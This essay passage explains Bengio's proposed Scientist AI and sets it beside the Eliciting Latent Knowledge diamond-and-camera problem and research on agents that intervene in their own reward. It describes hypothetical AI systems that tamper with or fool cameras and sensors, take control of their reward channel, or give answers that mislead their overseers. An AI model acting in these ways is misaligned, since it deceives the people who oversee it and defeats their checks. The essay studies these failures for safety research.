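In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The system would treat what people write as observations of their actions, not as truths. Davidson's interpreter treats Karla's sentences in much the same way, since the notebook records that she holds a sentence true, not whether it is true.

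LawZero is the nonprofit institute that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported in November 2026 that researchers were still building it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out what the design must achieve, though not a finished method for achieving it. The system would handle text in these steps:

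1. Software sorts every record into factual observations and communication acts. Factual observations are measured values, outputs of computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else is a communication act.
2. The software rewrites each communication act so that it states only that someone said something. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated this in 2025.
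3. A component called the Explainer proposes latent variables that might account for the record. If somebody asserted *x*, these must include whether *x* is true. The Explainer can add others, such as whether the author had a reason to lie.
4. Another component, the Predictor, estimates how probable each of these is and how well they explain the record. Training moves its estimates towards those that Bayes' rule would give for all the records together.
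5. A user can then ask whether *x* is true, instead of asking what somebody would say about *x*.

Suppose the system starts with a 50% probability that a compound dissolves in water, then reads a written claim that it does. A careful chemist might write this 30% of the time if it were true and 3% if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. A salesman might write it 30% of the time if it were true and 27% if it were false, so his claim raises the probability only to 53%. The system can learn from both claims without assuming that either is true.

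Some records are hard to classify as facts or communication acts. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but it is a scientific theory that nobody measured directly or proved like a theorem. Elsewhere, they treat published theories as communication acts. They let the designers mark some scientific statements as facts, so in these cases the system relies on the designers' judgment.

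The example of the compound also assumes what the authors mean by "dissolves". When an old book calls the whale a fish, the Explainer has to consider whether the whale is a fish, but the design doesn't require it to consider how the author used "fish". Bengio and colleagues do want the Predictor to express unresolved ambiguity as uncertainty rather than settle confidently on a misreading. Requiring a variable for each author's usage would bring the design closer to radical interpretation.

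### What the truth variable could come to stand for

For most claims *x*, no record states whether *x* is true, so the Predictor has to learn what "*x* is true" stands for from how it helps explain what people say. "*x* is true" might therefore come to stand for something else that explains what they say, such as whether well-informed people accept *x*.

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid. In the 1980s, researchers found that a bacterium causes many of them. Suppose we train a system only on what doctors wrote before that discovery. A variable for whether stress is the main cause of ulcers could explain these writings, but so could a variable for whether doctors believed it was.

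Accepted opinion is actually closer to the data. What doctors think affects what they write directly, while the causes of ulcers affect it only by way of what doctors think. If *F* is the fact, *A* is what doctors accept and *R* is what they write, then

> P(*R* | *A*, *F*) = P(*R* | *A*).

Once the system models what doctors accept about the cause of ulcers, modeling the real cause as well wouldn't help it predict what they write. This is another case of the distance problem, with doctors' opinions as the nearer cause instead of retinal stimulation.

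Bengio and colleagues still expect the variable to stand for the fact. One fact can explain what many people say in different languages and settings, as well as what instruments record. Facts also constrain one another, whereas two people can contradict each other and the records of what they said will both still be correct. A variable with a strange hidden meaning would also take longer to describe, which would lower its starting probability under the kind of prior they suggest. Such a prior typically halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit of description, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable at the start.

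This argument is strongest where there are plenty of measurements. For example, a bacterium explains why ulcer patients recover after taking antibiotics, while doctors' opinions don't. The argument is weaker where measurements are scarce or happen to agree with accepted opinion, because opinions also spread across languages, and experts try to keep theirs consistent. A good model would probably represent both the fact and the opinion, but it would still have to connect "*x* is true" to the right one. Bengio and colleagues present their claims about this as assumptions that need testing.

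Training would also penalise the Predictor for inconsistent probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that a well-trained Predictor should give the same answer whether it estimates a probability directly or averages over latent explanations:

> Q(*y*) = Σ Q(*y* | *z*) Q(*z*),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate, *y* is the statement in question and the sum runs over the possible explanations *z*. Suppose the Predictor gives a 50% chance that a river has flooded. It also gives a 90% chance that the bridge is closed if the river has flooded and a 10% chance if it hasn't. It should then give a 50% chance that the bridge is closed. *Latent Coherence* cites earlier work in which language models broke even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to one.

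Consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that a model tracks facts rather than opinions, because probabilities about what doctors accept can also be perfectly consistent. Davidson needed the principle of correspondence as well as the principle of coherence for much the same reason.

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether the system's answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, respect entailments and contradictions, and differ between "*x* is true" and "someone said *x*". A variable for accepted opinion could pass all these tests, since what experts accept also differs from what any one person said. For a harder test, researchers could take a case like the ulcers, train the system on the old writings together with the measurements that later overturned them, and see whether its answers for "*x* is true" agree with the measurements or the writings.

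### The diamond and the camera

A similar problem arises when the evidence comes from a camera. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by operating the machinery in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show under each possible plan, then carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. The video might show a diamond because the diamond is safe, or because somebody has tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the system probably has to represent the tampering somewhere. The researchers want to train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the system has inferred.

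People can label training examples with confidence only when they can tell what happened. Two very different reporters could do equally well on those examples. The direct translator finds the answer in the system's own representation of the vault, while the human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
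|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | A diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only in the last case, which a person who had only the video would wrongly label "yes". If the training data includes such mistakes, they favour the human simulator.

This is like radical interpretation with a machine as the speaker. The researchers want to know which of its internal states is about the diamond, and two interpretations fit everything they have observed. As in the television case, an answer can be true under one interpretation and false under the other.

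One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other viewers and then label the result herself. A reporter that simulates the viewers would make mistakes in training. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for every trick people could think of, would still answer correctly in training. It would fail later if the system used a trick based on physics that no human understood. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could simulate the best-informed people too, and that the system might still know things they didn't.

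The direct translator might also be hard to define. A person thinks of the diamond as an object that is either in the vault or not. The system might instead represent what is at each point in space, and a program could then search those points for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues suggest that in the worst case, the system's representation might have no parts that correspond to familiar objects.

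Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposals for solving the problem. One starts with a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond in place. If the thief raises the screen twice as fast on each attempt, it eventually goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The human simulator then changes its answer from "no" to "yes", although the last two thefts were almost identical. Researchers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the system's internal state barely changes. The Alignment Research Center objects that a system might store what it knows as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change to the state but describes a very different world. Ludwig's objection about similarity applies here too, because the penalty works only if researchers can say which internal states are alike.

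Christiano and colleagues are looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so these counterexamples show only what could go wrong. They say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce.

Scientist AI would avoid part of the problem by stating its latent variables in ordinary language, so it wouldn't need a separate reporter to translate them. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might still contain knowledge it can't put into words. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* summarizes Bengio's view as being that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. This is reassuring only if the system's sentences mean what they seem to mean. If it has learned to use "The diamond is in the vault" to mean that the camera shows the diamond there, a confident answer could mislead everyone without being a lie.

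Bengio and colleagues think that their case for safety doesn't require a full solution. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it gives the Predictor no incentive to steer events. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to understate the danger consistently across many questions, and they argue that very few possible Predictors would do this by accident. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

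> P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, and *C* is an upper bound on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem measures danger by the probabilities that the data support. Bengio and colleagues say it is a separate question whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. Even a Predictor with no hidden goals could approve a plan to fake a clean video if it took such a video as proof of safety.

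### A reward with two possible causes

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, find a related ambiguity in agents that learn from rewards. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a simple version. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 rating how good the world is. An agent gets this number through a camera and chooses actions to maximize its reward. So far, the reward has matched the number both on the box and in the camera image. A distal model predicts that future rewards will match the number on the box, while a proximal model predicts that they will match the one in the image.

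The agent can test this by putting paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent rejects the distal model. From then on, it tries to control what reaches the camera, whatever the box displays.

The proximal model correctly describes how the equipment works, because the reward does depend on the image. But the people who set up the camera wanted the agent to care about the number on the box. The experiment shows which event produces the reward, not what people meant the reward to indicate. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and that no observation can refute this conclusion.

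An agent that reaches this conclusion has a reason to interfere with its own instruments. A predictor has no such reason if its training never rewards it for making the image look good. This supports Bengio's preference for predictors over agents, but a predictor still has to learn the difference between the box and its image.

### Separating a thing from its reading

Suppose the vault also has a scale under the pedestal and a probe that measures how well the stone conducts heat, which diamond does much better than glass. Someone then changes one thing at a time:

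| Intervention | Camera | Scale | Heat probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A diamond | 10 grams | Conducts well |
| Cover the lens | Black | 10 grams | Conducts well |
| Swap in a glass copy of the same weight | A diamond | 10 grams | Conducts poorly |
| Remove the diamond | An empty pedestal | 0 grams | Nothing to measure |

Covering the lens changes the image but not the readings from the scale or the probe. A model that treated the diamond and its image as the same thing would wrongly predict that the pedestal gets lighter when the image goes black. The scale isn't enough either, because it measures only weight and can't distinguish the diamond from the glass copy.

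Adding cameras helps much less when a thief can fool them all at once. Suppose cameras guard a diamond, and a thief has a 10% chance of fooling any one of them. If success with one camera doesn't affect the chance with another, the thief has a one in a thousand chance of fooling three at once. But if all the cameras send their pictures to the same computer, and the thief fools them by replacing the pictures there, the chance stays at 10% however many cameras there are. "The diamond is there" could then stand for "the cameras show a diamond", and each new camera would only add another reading.

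A defender of the proximal reading can also add the scale and the probe to the list. But suppose someone brings in an X-ray machine never before used in the vault. A model that represents a diamond can predict what the machine will show, because it also represents how X-rays generally affect diamonds. A list of the old instruments' readings can't predict the new result, which someone has to add afterward. This is a good reason to prefer the distal model, though it doesn't rule out Montminy's kind of reinterpretation.

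Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools all the sensors at once. The owners would then have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

Scientist AI's sorting rules clearly distinguish facts from reports, but not facts from readings. A "directly measured value" could mean that a thermometer displayed −2 degrees or that the air was at −2 degrees. The difference matters because the system treats every recorded observation as true. Suppose a bucket of water beside the thermometer stays liquid. If the recorded observation is that the air was below freezing, no later evidence can make that less probable, and the system has to explain the liquid water some other way, such as by salt in the water.

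Now suppose the record contains only what the thermometer displayed. If freezing and milder air were equally likely beforehand, and the thermometer is right 95% of the time, the reading makes it 95% probable that the air was below freezing. If water like this stays liquid in 2% of frosts and always in milder air, the liquid water in the bucket lowers that probability to 28%. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors in the records and suggest checking data quality. It would be more reliable to treat instruments as the design already treats people, by recording what they displayed and inferring the temperature.

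Someone also has to carry out the interventions. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 proposal that a system can use its probabilistic predictions to design experiments without being an agent. In the later design, the results would go into a larger dataset for the next round of training. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) presents the opposing view that agency is central to how AI systems can become more intelligent, because acting helped with learning and problem-solving when intelligence evolved. It also treats agency as a distinctive source of risk.

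Anyone can cover the lens, as long as the data record that it was done on purpose. But an agent can choose its next experiment as soon as it has the last result, while the Predictor has to wait for more training. This delay is a real disadvantage when one experiment depends on another, and Bengio and colleagues accept it to keep the consequences of the Predictor's answers out of its training.

Zitnik (2026) reports in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories then confirmed. But the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". A computer can check many mathematical solutions almost immediately, while a biological test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

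Laboratory results are readings too. Suppose an AI system is looking for a compound that blocks an enzyme, and the test measures light from a glowing substance that the enzyme produces. A compound that absorbs this light would dim the sample without blocking the enzyme, and repeating the test would give the same false result. Measuring the amount of the substance by its mass would expose the mistake, because that method doesn't depend on light.

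### From visible events to values

People can check claims about present, visible events most directly, because they can intervene on those events and measure them in independent ways. Theories need more indirect tests. For example, doctors can test whether a bacterium causes an ulcer by killing it and seeing whether the patient recovers. Scientist AI would treat published theories as hypotheses and judge them by how well they fit direct observations, not by how many experts accept them.

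Some differences between theories would remain unresolved. Bengio and colleagues mention two causal models, one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which the reverse holds. Their framework can't distinguish these, but the choice makes no practical difference. The problem is more serious if two theories agree about every experiment so far but disagree about one that nobody can afford to run.

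Nobody can intervene on a medieval volcanic eruption. Several chronicles may describe it, but the chroniclers could have copied one another. A layer of ash in polar ice is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what anyone wrote. Bengio and colleagues assume that causal laws don't change over time, so experiments on how ash spreads today can also help interpret the old layer. But if one chronicle reports what a king said at dinner and no other trace survives, the system can only estimate how reliable such chronicles usually are.

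Bengio and colleagues class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the system can only infer how probable they are. They point out that a statement such as "Given these data, the probability that Karla believes it is raining is below 30%" is definitely true or false, so a system with enough computing power could get it right. But even a correct estimate doesn't establish whether Karla believes it is raining. Interventions can provide more evidence, as when the interpreter let a speaker set a net for a rabbit or a hare.

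Values are the hardest case. The system would record "Torture is wrong" as something a person said, and people can accept that record whether or not they think moral claims can be true. Bengio and colleagues say that if moral claims can be true, the system is not guaranteed to find the moral truth. No measurement could show that everyone was wrong about torture the way antibiotics showed that doctors were wrong about ulcers. A variable for moral truth and one for accepted opinion might therefore fit the data equally well, however much the system learned.

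This matters when people use the system to screen AI agents, because somebody has to specify which outcomes count as harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave this decision to people and want the system to allow for several interpretations of what those people specify. If the harm is a missing diamond, a scale and a heat probe can help check the system's estimate, but if the harm is an agent's unfair decision, people also have to settle what they mean by "unfair".
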